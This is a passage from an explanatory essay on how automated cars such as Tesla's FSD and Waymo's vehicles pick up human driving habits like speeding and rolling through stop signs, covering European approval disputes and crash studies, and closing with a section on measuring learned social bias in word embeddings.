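It is unclear how far the clips replaced the rules. Greenspun (2023) quotes Shroff's explanation from the book that the car's path no longer depends "only on rules" but "also" on the network. Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) gives the explanation without either "only" or "also", which makes the change sound complete. The software on Musk's April drive still contained a bare minimum of rules. InsideEVs reports that Musk said on a later livestreamed drive that the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. If so, the car would have learned both to stop at them and to roll through them, although Tesla could still have made it stop by choosing clips of drivers who stopped.

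### How often people roll and speed

Plain cloning copies a habit in proportion to how common it is, so the habit's rate among human drivers gives a first estimate of its rate in a car that learned from them.

The evidence on how often drivers stop completely at stop signs is poor. Tesery's *Tesla's Unveiling of FSD V12*, a vendor's blog post about Musk's demonstration, puts the share who do at under 0.5%. The figure is second-hand and depends on how a stop is defined. A car creeping at 1 km/h looks stationary to a bystander, but its speed sensor still registers movement. Visconti, citing Isaacson, reports that a US safety agency was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to roll through stop signs as human drivers do.

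If the figure is even roughly right, a network that cloned unselected drivers would almost always roll through stop signs. FSD version 12, which Musk demonstrated, apparently did not. Testers quoted by Carscoops found that it took some time to stop completely and would not roll through as most people do. Something must have outweighed the human habit, perhaps the choice of clips, extra weight on the rare full stops or an added rule. The recall had given Tesla a strong reason to use any of these. The testers' experience conflicts with reports in Tett's column that Tesla's cars were increasingly creeping across stop signs. The reports may concern different versions of the software, and neither they nor the testers give a count.

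Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, includes results from repeated drives on fixed routes in six European cities. The safety driver let FSD handle 2,516 of 2,707 stop signs without taking over, a pass rate of 93%. This was the second-lowest rate among 24 kinds of situation, above only staying out of bus lanes. The results do not include the reasons for the 191 failures. The car may have rolled through the sign, missed it or pulled out in front of someone, and only rolling through would suggest a copied habit.

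Over ten days in May 2023, Waymo's cars recorded the speeds of hundreds of thousands of other vehicles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) found, from more than a million observations, that drivers exceeded the limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on the road's speed limit. Axios' *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* (2023) gives a figure of 33% for San Francisco streets with limits of 25 and 30 mph. The 47% came from Phoenix, which has more wide main roads, according to Government Technology. A later analysis by Waymo (2025) gives a range of 33% to 49% across road types in the two cities.

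Waymo has an interest in these results. Its *Past the limit* (2023) contrasts human drivers with its own cars, which the company says it designed to follow the speed limit. *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (2025), by Waymo employees Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, used the later data to estimate the benefit if every driver kept to the limit. Still, the method could as easily understate speeding as overstate it, because a driver stuck behind a Waymo that keeps to the limit cannot speed.

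In these cities speeding is common, but at any given moment most drivers are within the limit. A car that always took the most likely action would tend to obey speed limits, even if the same method made it roll through stop signs. A car trained to reduce squared error might not obey them. Suppose that in a 25 mph zone, 60 of 100 drivers drive at 24 mph and the other 40 drive at 33 mph. The car would learn the average, 27.6 mph, and speed slightly on every trip, even though most of the drivers it learned from did not speed.

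### Keeping pace with traffic

In *Article 39*, Tesla describes the core of FSD as a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla also asks regulators to let FSD exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic. The issue has become part of a wider European dispute over FSD. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" to learn that the system could exceed posted limits, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads* (2026).

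Matching the traffic is run-time conformity, but someone still has to build in that tendency. Tesla seems to have programmed at least part of it, because FSD has a setting called Contextual Max Speed that the driver can turn off. According to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, the Czech transport ministry has drawn attention to a function that adapts the car's maximum speed to the traffic when the software has low confidence in the limit it has recognised.

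On that description, the software infers the speed limit from how fast other drivers are going. This is reasonable when a lorry has hidden the sign, as a person new to the area might do the same. However, the evidence is biased, because on a clear road drivers exceed the limit far more often than they fall well short of it. If most nearby cars are speeding, the software will infer too high a limit and the car will speed too.

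### The Brussels test

In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a new Tesla Model 3 with FSD for about 400 km. The test included 29 stretches of road in the Brussels region with a 30 km/h limit, and the car exceeded the limit on 16 of them (55%).

The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the car's average speed on those stretches as 44 km/h. Auto.cz explains that the testers recorded the car's top speed on each stretch and that 44 km/h is the average of these peaks where it sped, so the car did not necessarily cruise at that speed. In clearly marked zones with free-flowing traffic, it sped on 59% of stretches, with an average peak of nearly 46 km/h.

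The car's settings make two explanations for its speeding less likely. The testers had set Speed Offset, the percentage by which a driver lets the car exceed the recognised limit, to zero, so the driver had not permitted it to speed. They had also turned off Contextual Max Speed, so the car was not programmed to match the speed of traffic, although the network might still have learned to do so.

The remaining explanations are a copied habit and a system error, and the car's screen suggests an error. In many cases it briefly showed the 30 km/h limit read from the sign, then showed 50 as the limit in force, and the car set its speed by the higher figure. The displayed limit was wrong on about 90% of the stretches. A car that peaked at 44 km/h was therefore within the limit it was using. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* states that the city's general limit is 30 km/h and that only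 certain major roads have limits of 50 or 70. An outdated map, or software that assumed 50 km/h on city streets, would produce this pattern, but the test cannot show whether either was the cause.

The wrong limit only partly explains the car's speed. The car displayed it on about 90% of the stretches but sped on only 55%, so something else kept it slow on the rest. That might have been traffic, the shape of the street or what the network had learned about how people drive in such places. The group also tested 12 residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h. The car broke the limit in five, with peaks averaging about 26 km/h. In two thirds of the zones it displayed a higher limit, usually 30 or 50. Perhaps the displayed limit caps the car's speed and learned habits determine how fast it drives below that cap. In that case both contributed to the speeding, since displaying the correct limit would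 have stopped the habits from taking the car over it.

Tesla could test this by correcting the limit in the software and repeating the drives. If the car then kept to 30, the wrong limit would be enough to explain the speeding. Researchers without access to the software could measure local drivers' speeds on the same stretches. Similar peaks would make copying more plausible, though not certain, because FSD learned from drivers in many places. According to newmobility.news, Swedish and Finnish officials complain that FSD's training data come largely from Californian roads. Tesla has also had trained operators drive nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe to provide better examples.

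The car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver had to stop some of the attempts. The car did not display the correct 30 km/h limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. The overtaking seems more likely to be a copied habit than the speeding does, because passing a slow cyclist with enough room is normal and legal on most streets, so the recordings probably contain many examples. It becomes a violation when the system fails to detect that a different rule applies. In its own tests on cyclist roads, Tesla expected the car to "safely overtake or yield", and none of its six test cities was in Belgium. EVwire reports that a separate 5,000 km test on Belgian roads was meant to cover bicycle streets.

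CleanTechnica (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a video of an FSD drive in the Netherlands. Some narrow Dutch roads have no centre line, only a dotted line along each side, and two oncoming cars have to cross the dotted lines to pass each other. The Tesla tended to stay between the lines, as drivers do nearly everywhere else, and this almost forced oncoming cars off the road. One drive is not enough to tell whether FSD had learned this habit too broadly or had misjudged the width of the road.

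Johanna.be also reported that the car was cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them unprompted. Labellers looking for five-star driving would favour clips of this behaviour, so Tesla's selection may have passed on good habits as well as some bad ones.

The test was small, and the group has a cause to promote. It used one car in dry weather, between 17:00 on 20 July and 10:00 on 22 July according to The Brussels Times. Even if the group had picked the 29 stretches at random, a result of 16 would be compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 72%. The finding about the display is stronger, because an error on nine stretches in ten is unlikely to be due to chance and does not depend on how the testers judged the car's driving.

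The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, replied that FSD is a learning system that adapts over time and that the driver remains fully responsible. But training on more recordings of human driving would not remove a habit that most drivers share. If the fault is in a map or a default value, someone has to correct it.

### Tesla's speed study

Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the Brussels test. Reuters notes that the company had released a study earlier in September 2026, which concluded that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. *Article 39* contains a study with much the same conclusion, but Reuters does not give enough detail to confirm that it is the same study.

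The study in *Article 39* uses 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which Tesla's FSD had exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of what Tesla calls high-speed cases, the car was travelling at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic. In 99.9% of cases, it went no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

These figures do not contradict Johanna.be's. The study sampled only cases of speeding, so it cannot show how often FSD speeds. It also measures speeding against the limit the system detected. If "detected" means the limit the car goes by, a car driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone while it displays a limit of 50 would not count as speeding.

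The study also cannot show whether a car speeds out of learned habit or to match the traffic around it. If a car is above the limit but no faster than the median, at least half of the cars around it are also above the limit. A car that copies how people usually drive on that road may well drive at the same speed as one that matches its neighbours. To distinguish the two, Tesla would have to compare the car's speed on the same roads with and without other traffic.

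### Red lights and opposing lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It covers about 2.9 million cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths.

In 18 complaints and one media report, people alleged that a car did not stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully or displayed the wrong signal. Six more reports describe crashes after a car entered a junction on red, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In other reports, cars allegedly turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines, tried to enter a road the wrong way despite the signs, or went straight on from a turn-only lane.

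People do all of these things at times, but copying seems a poor explanation for running red lights. At least some of the cars stopped fully and then set off while the light was still red, which few drivers do. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A habit learned from many drivers should show up at many different junctions, so repeated incidents at one suggest that something about its layout or signals caused the errors.

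The lane violations are harder to attribute to either imitation or error. A driver who notices too late that she is in a turning lane may go straight on, and recordings of this could have passed the graders if she did it smoothly. Drivers also cross double yellow lines to get round obstacles, as the car did with ordinary lane lines in Shroff's demonstration, and a network might repeat the manoeuvre where there is no obstacle. People drive towards oncoming traffic much less often, so error is more likely there. The reports do not establish which explanation is right in any particular case. The counts also cannot be turned into rates, since many violations end without a crash or a complaint, and Tesla puts FSD's distance in 2025 at nearly 2 billion miles.

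NHTSA is mainly asking whether these manoeuvres happen too suddenly for the driver to intervene, not where the behaviour came from. But its information request to Tesla defines FSD to include the data that contribute to its performance, so the answers might cover training. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that complaints had reached 62 by December 2025 and that the agency had moved Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026.

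NHTSA has since upgraded a different investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that indicates the problem may be real and significant. That investigation covers how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. The American cases are also poor evidence about the Brussels test because, according to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, the US and EU versions of FSD are not comparable.

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, its ride-hailing cars, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three video links as the petitioner's supporting evidence. The cars may not have detected that the lower limit was in force, or they may have driven at the speed people usually drive there.

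Waymo's illegal U-turns raise the same problem. Bindley describes two police officers in San Bruno, California, who were discussing how Waymos were starting to drive more like people when a Waymo made a U-turn in front of them, beside a sign that prohibited it. Waymo may have allowed its cars to turn more assertively, the software may have learned the manoeuvre from drivers, or the car may have missed the sign. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully at stop signs, so if it has let them drive less strictly, it has not done so for every rule.

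Logs, settings and training data could settle many of these cases, but little of this material is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the page for NHTSA's low-visibility investigation. Nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same problem with crashes in which federal filings listed FSD or Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance system, as engaged.

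## Whether a car should drive like the people around it

Copying some human habits may make a car drive better. Traffic law leaves much of driving open, such as how large a gap to pull into or how briskly to set off, and a car has little to guide these choices except what other drivers do. The law does set rules for speed and stop signs, but many drivers ignore them. Most of the evidence for driving like other people concerns the choices the law leaves open, while the fiercest public argument, over Tesla's speed settings in Europe, is about a legal rule.

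### The case for fitting in

In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' expectations where interests conflict, for instance at a roundabout or on a slip road. Their definition includes local driving cultures and both formal and informal rules. They expect cars that drive this way to make traffic safer and more efficient while automated and human-driven cars share the road.

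The reasoning is plausible. A driver waiting to turn across traffic predicts what an oncoming car will do from what cars usually do there, and a driver close behind another car relies on it not to brake without reason. But Dong and colleagues offer this as an expectation rather than a result. For their review, they started from 1,542 search records, mapped the methods researchers use, and deliberately left out detailed discussion of the studies' findings.

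Sometimes following the formal rule produces an awkward result. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) describes Lucas Suryana's doctoral work at Delft University of Technology. Suryana considers a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. A car that only follows the rules stays there while a queue forms behind it. Suryana added a layer of software that weighs people's reasons and expectations alongside the rules and safety. Many drivers would wait for a clear view and cross the line, and probably no one would be worse off if the car did the same and left the cyclist enough room. But the habit could easily spread to the wrong places. On Belgian cycle streets, where the law forbids overtaking cyclists, the Tesla in the Brussels test repeatedly tried to overtake them.

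A car that yields too readily can also get stuck. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a game-theoretic argument by Adam Millard-Ball that if automated cars always yield, everyone else does best to take the gap. Suppose a driver at a junction gains 1 point by going first and loses 1,000 in a collision. If the other driver fails to give way once in 100 times, and each failure causes a collision, going first loses her about 9 points on average, so she waits. Against a car that always gives way, she gains a point every time she goes first. Once drivers learn this, the automated car may have to wait at a busy junction until the traffic thins out.

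Millard-Ball's argument supports a car that takes its turn when it has the right of way, and perhaps one that edges forward to signal that it is about to go. It doesn't support speeding or rolling through stop signs, because a car can use its right of way without breaking any rule.

### What passengers want

Copying the owner's driving may not make a car the most comfortable for its owner. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). Volunteers first drove in a simulator. In a later session they rode in a simulated automated car that used several driving styles, including their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also preferred whichever style they believed to be theirs, but they usually drove more aggressively than that.

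When these people asked for a car that drives as they do, they had in mind the way they think they drive. A company that copied their actual driving would have given them a car they liked less. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation, so a single setting on a scale from cautious to bold would not have captured them.

The experiment was small and took place in a simulator, where nobody is late for work or at risk of injury. Passengers also do not always want a car to drive more cautiously than they would. Franziska Hartwich, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2018) compared younger and older drivers in a simulator. The younger drivers were more comfortable with a familiar style, but the older ones preferred an unfamiliar style that was faster than their own driving, which had slowed with age. Both studies suggest that a person's own driving is a poor guide to how she wants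 to be driven, though whether she would prefer a more cautious or a faster style depends on the person.

Tesla lets drivers in the United States choose how their car drives, with modes that range from Sloth and Chill to Hurry and Mad Max, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. Leaving the choice to the customer is reasonable for how hard the car accelerates, but less reasonable for how fast it passes a school, because the passenger bears only part of the risk. A slow car also mostly annoys people outside it, such as Tett, who had to stop at every sign because the driverless car in front of her did.

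### How other drivers respond

In October 2026 Yueying Chu, Ying Gao, Peng Liu and Zhigang Xu published *Automated vehicles drive safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios* in the journal Communications Engineering. As Lott reported for The Epoch Times, they found from existing driving data that automated cars followed other vehicles more safely and smoothly than people did. People driving behind an automated car went more slowly, because it was slower, but they also followed it more closely. Other drivers more often cut into the long gaps that automated cars leave in front. The study did not look at overtaking.

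The first finding agrees with an earlier paper, *Autonomous Vehicle’s Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which analysed public recordings from Waymo's cars and also found them much safer than human drivers at following other cars. Crashes are too rare to count in such recordings, so the paper used surrogate measures, which are quantities that stand in for crashes, such as the time gap to the car ahead.

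The closer following is also well established, though researchers disagree about how dangerous it is. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* cites work on Waymo's recordings in which people behind an automated car kept shorter gaps and varied their speed more. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites studies in which the gaps were shorter but the speeds were steadier and the time to collision was longer. Time to collision is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the follower is closing on it. A driver 25 metres back and closing at 5 metres per second has 5 seconds, and one 15 metres back and closing at 1 metre per second has 15. The closer driver is in less immediate danger, but she has 10 metres less in which to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly.

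Chu and colleagues think the most likely reason for the short gaps is that automated cars hold such a steady speed that the drivers behind feel comfortable following more closely. Some of the effect may occur without any change in attitude, because drivers drop back less often when the car ahead seldom slows down. A field experiment by Soni and colleagues suggests another explanation. Participants accepted smaller gaps when they pulled out in front of what they took to be an automated car, and *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* reports that the researchers attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. The car had a hidden human driver, so the participants were responding to their beliefs about automated cars as much as to anything the car did. Other researchers cited in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* argue that trust in the technology explains drivers' reactions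 better than the car's behaviour does.

Automated cars irritate some drivers. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, sorted 36 drivers into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups and took them through encounters with automated and human-driven cars in a web-based experiment. The aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious and less comfortable with the automated cars, and were more likely to behave aggressively towards them. The drivers answered questionnaires and did not drive real cars.

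At 50 km/h, an automated car that stays two seconds behind the one in front leaves 28 metres, which is plenty of room for someone to cut in. That gap is a large part of what makes the car safer, and giving way to the people who cut in takes little time. Each one delays the car by about two seconds while it restores its distance, so even 20 of them would add only about 40 seconds. An engineer could copy the human gap of one second, or 14 metres, which would put most people off cutting in, but the car would lose much of its safety advantage.

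The drivers behind are harder to deal with, because the car cannot make them drop back. It can avoid braking suddenly, which matters more if they follow closely because they have learned to expect a smooth ride. To be predictable to them, the car has to drive more evenly than people do.

### Waymo's turn and its crash record

By 2025 Waymo had decided that its cars were too timid and was trying to make them more assertive so that they would fit into busy city traffic. The quick starts that Bindley described were part of this effort, though the illegal U-turns may not have been. If timid cars provoke the people around them, those people would probably collide with them more often.

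Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo has to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people report only some of theirs to the police, so a plain comparison would make Waymo look worse than it is. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all the highly automated cars in the federal data, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of the crash involvements.

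On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The last figure is evidence against the fear that careful cars invite rear-end collisions. It is also the smallest of the three reductions, which would be expected if people follow these cars too closely. If the overall crash rate falls to 32% of the human rate but the rate of being struck from behind falls only to 60%, rear-end strikes make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Someone reading Waymo's crash reports could easily conclude that its cars attract rear-end collisions, even though they have fewer per mile than human drivers do.

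The 68% is a single figure for the whole period, so it does not show whether Waymo's cars became more or less safe as they grew more assertive. It also leaves out violations that do not cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal throughout the United States and could kill someone. Nobody has shown that the new assertiveness caused this, but a low crash rate does not rule it out.

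### Speed, and what changes with a fleet

The usual argument for matching the speed of traffic is that a slower car is itself a hazard. It goes back to David Solomon's 1964 study of crashes on American rural highways, which found that both slower and faster drivers crashed more often than those near the average speed. The finding about slower drivers has not held up well. Some of the slow cars were slowing down to turn, which is risky for other reasons. In Adelaide, Craig Kloeden and colleagues (1997) compared cars that had been in injury crashes with cars that passed the same places without crashing. On streets with a 60 km/h limit, they found that the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, but did not increase significantly for cars below it.

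In Göran Nilsson's power model, a rule of thumb he fitted to the results of changes in Swedish speed limits, fatal crashes rise with about the fourth power of the average speed on a road. If all the traffic drives 10% faster, fatal crashes increase by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. If it drives 50% faster, they increase about fivefold. These figures are rough, because later analyses found a lower power on city streets and the model describes whole streams of traffic rather than one car.

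A single car that keeps to the speed limit mostly affects the drivers stuck behind it, but a large fleet changes the average speed. Suppose drivers on a street with a 30 km/h limit average 36 km/h, and automated cars replace 30% of them. If the automated cars drive at 30 km/h, the average falls to 34.2 km/h even if the other drivers don't change their speed. Those drivers may well adjust too. In a driving simulator, people stayed closer to the limit when more of the cars around them were automated and kept to it, though they also followed more closely.

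If the automated cars match the traffic instead, the average stays at 36. As the fleet grows, each car increasingly takes its speed from other automated cars doing the same, and the rule does nothing to bring them back towards the limit. Tesla's finding that FSD, when speeding, seldom exceeds the median speed of nearby traffic is reassuring for one car among human drivers, but would be much less so if half the cars on the road were Teslas.

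*Automated driving to improve traffic safety and energy efficiency* (2026), from the Finnish research institute VTT, gives estimates from a European project that VTT worked on. The project used data from real automated cars to simulate traffic in which 30% of passenger cars were automated. In the simulation, fatal accidents fell by 20% on motorways and 22% in towns. Journeys took up to 4% longer, or at most 72 seconds on a half-hour trip, partly because the automated cars aimed for different speeds and partly because traffic took other routes. New kinds of accident, such as those caused by a car slowing or stopping because it cannot carry on, came to only 0.3% on motorways.

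The simulation combines all the effects of automation, including quicker reactions, so it does not show how many lives the lower speeds alone would save. European carmakers also took part in the project. The simulation does suggest that careful automated cars would lengthen journeys only slightly, and lost time is the main practical complaint against them.

### Tesla's speed settings in Europe

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands with both functions that let the car exceed the posted limit: Speed Offset, which the driver sets, and Contextual Max Speed, which follows the traffic. The offset could be up to 50%, though the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, noted that on motorways the car could not exceed Finland's legal maximum of 120 km/h, according to Just Auto.

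The approval rests on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation, which lets a member state exempt a new technology from rules it does not fit if it is at least as safe as those rules require. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* argues that FSD meets such a standard because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly, and that more than 18 months of assessment and testing confirm this. According to RDW, quoted in translation in Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the offset allows the system to depart from the limit where safety and the flow of traffic require it.

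That reason suits Contextual Max Speed better than Speed Offset. A driver who wants to keep up with traffic needs a car that speeds up and slows down with it. The Reuters report describes the offset as a margin that the driver chooses and doesn't mention traffic. If that is how it works, the car will use the margin even on an empty road.

The Swedish Transport Administration objected early. In a letter of 30 April 2026, which Reuters obtained through a freedom of information request, it told the EU's technical committee on motor vehicles that allowing automated cars to speed as a matter of routine could weaken both traffic law and the safety gains that automation is supposed to bring. The agency recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. Sweden's vote is cast by a separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, which had raised concerns with Tesla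 and RDW but was still working out its position when Reuters reported on the letter.

Officials in Estonia and Denmark gave the opposite answer, that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. This determines who pays the fine but does little to protect pedestrians, because the car travels at the same speed whoever is responsible. It is also hard to reconcile with a setting whose only use is to let the car exceed the speed limit. Even in Estonia, which approved the system, an official said that speeding remained a concern.

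In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning organisation in Brussels, published *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), which called on the European Commission and member states to reject both functions. The relevant technical rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers the approval of driver control assistance systems. Traficom agrees that the contextual setting deviates from current legislation. That alone need not prevent approval, because Article 39 exists for technology that deviates from the rules. But Tesla still has to show that the result is at least as safe, and it is hard to see how a function for exceeding the speed limit could help with that. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* adds that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance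 equipment already compulsory in the EU.

The vote will affect more than one company's cars. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if member states authorise the system, Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the general rules by proposing changes to Regulation 171. Just Auto estimates that this would take about two years, after which all carmakers could use the technology. A speed margin that began as an exemption for one manufacturer might then become a standard feature across the fleet. ETSC also complains that the committee decides this behind closed doors.

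On 6 October the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced an agreement with Tesla to limit the excess to 10% and promised to press for quick approval throughout the EU. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the change, which Tesla had requested, on 3 November. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag adds that the other speed functions are off by default, although RDW did not list them. In Europe, the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW called the changes minor.

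The difference is large for people on foot. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, the old margin allowed 45 km/h, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, and the new one allows 33. A car that takes one second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second needs 13.3 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If a child steps out at that distance, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops just in time. A car at 33 km/h hits the child at about 18 km/h. A car at 45 km/h has hardly begun to brake and hits the child at about 43 km/h. An automated car may react faster, which would shorten the stopping distance at all three speeds, but it would still need more room to stop at higher speeds.

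Lowering the ceiling removed most of the danger, along with most of the argument for the function. A car limited to 33 km/h cannot keep pace with traffic at 40, so it obstructs the drivers behind it almost as much as a car at 30 would. It still commits a small, deliberate violation that many drivers would consider normal. In its letter to the committee, the Swedish Transport Administration had called for the function to be removed, which a lower ceiling does not do.

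By November, ten countries, including the Netherlands, allowed the system. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), dated 1 December, says the committee may vote at its meeting on 15 December. According to the Danish road authority, if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

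### Standards that say which human to match

Regulators who want automated cars to drive as well as people have to specify which people. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without those cars.

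Under British law, a person drives carelessly if her driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts base that standard on how people ought to drive rather than on how they actually drive. If nearly everyone rolls through a stop sign, a car that copies them matches the average driver but may still fail the standard.

The Act separately requires that a self-driving car be able to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This allows occasional errors and perhaps crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. A car that exceeds the speed limit by 10% whenever the driver wishes would be hard to describe as having a low risk of an infraction. Tesla's European system is not self-driving in the Act's sense, since a person has to supervise it.

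The phrase "careful and competent" doesn't specify how long a car may take to brake, but UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, gives some figures for motorway traffic. For a car that cuts in ahead, its guidance describes a skilled driver who takes 0.75 seconds to respond after recognising the risk and then brakes at up to 0.774 g, about three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. If that driver could have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it too.

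Researchers at TU Delft and Waymo published a more detailed reference driver in Nature Communications in June 2026. According to IO+, their model is the first to combine different ways of avoiding a collision, and it covers perception, the decision to brake or steer, and the manoeuvre. The researchers gave it the same information human drivers had in three emergencies: a car ahead that braked suddenly, an oncoming car that strayed into the lane, and a car that failed to give way. The model's braking reaction times were realistic, and its choices between braking and steering resembled people's. Waymo already uses the model to compare its cars with human drivers, and Arkady Zgonnikov of TU Delft thinks it could help regulators set measurable requirements for manufacturers.

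An accurate model of human drivers can still be the wrong standard. This model includes human limitations, as a good predictive model must, but before using it as a pass mark, a regulator would have to decide how alert and skilled the reference driver should be. A company that helped build the model has an interest in that decision, so it would be better for someone else to make it.

A model of emergency reactions also leaves out how fast the driver chose to go before the emergency. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a tall parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also said that, according to a model it had developed earlier, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes that the human would also have been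 driving at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw children and parked cars outside a school might have been driving at 10 mph, and might have stopped in time.

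## How prejudice passes from human text and decisions into models

A model can learn a prejudice in much the same way as a self-driving car learns a driving habit, but the prejudice is harder to detect. A video can show a car rolling past a stop sign, but a job application rejected out of prejudice looks like any other rejected application. The prejudice becomes visible only when someone compares how the model treats similar people from different groups. Researchers call a systematic difference in treatment between such groups a social bias.

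Models pick up bias from text by learning which words tend to appear together. They pick it up from records of past decisions when developers treat those decisions as the right answers in training. The classic studies date from 2016 to 2018. Engineers have since moved to other systems, but the ones studied were simple enough to show how the copying works.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

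Before language models could write fluently, programs that handled text often relied on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

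In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested GloVe, a widely used word embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that she associates flowers with pleasantness. WEAT replaces reaction times with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

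The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = w's average cosine with the words in A − w's average cosine with the words in B.

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words.

Suppose X contains "engineer" and "programmer", Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", A holds male words and B female ones. The cosines here are invented.

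| Target word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| programmer | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| librarian | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The averages are 0.10 for X and −0.10 for Y, and the standard deviation is 0.112, so d is 0.20 ÷ 0.112, or 1.79, out of a maximum of 2. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, researchers reassign the target words to the two sets in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least as large. Four words allow only six arrangements, so even the most extreme one has a one-in-six chance of occurring. Several of the real tests use eight words in each set, which allows 12,870 arrangements.

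An effect size can be large even when both sets of words lean the same way. If every s in the table were 0.2 higher, all four words would lean towards the male terms, but d would still be 1.79. In a test of age bias, young people's names came out as more pleasant than old people's, with an effect size of 1.21, but *ML-EAT* (2024) shows that both sets of names lean towards pleasant words. Dividing every s by ten would not change d either, so a large effect size can come from small differences in cosine.

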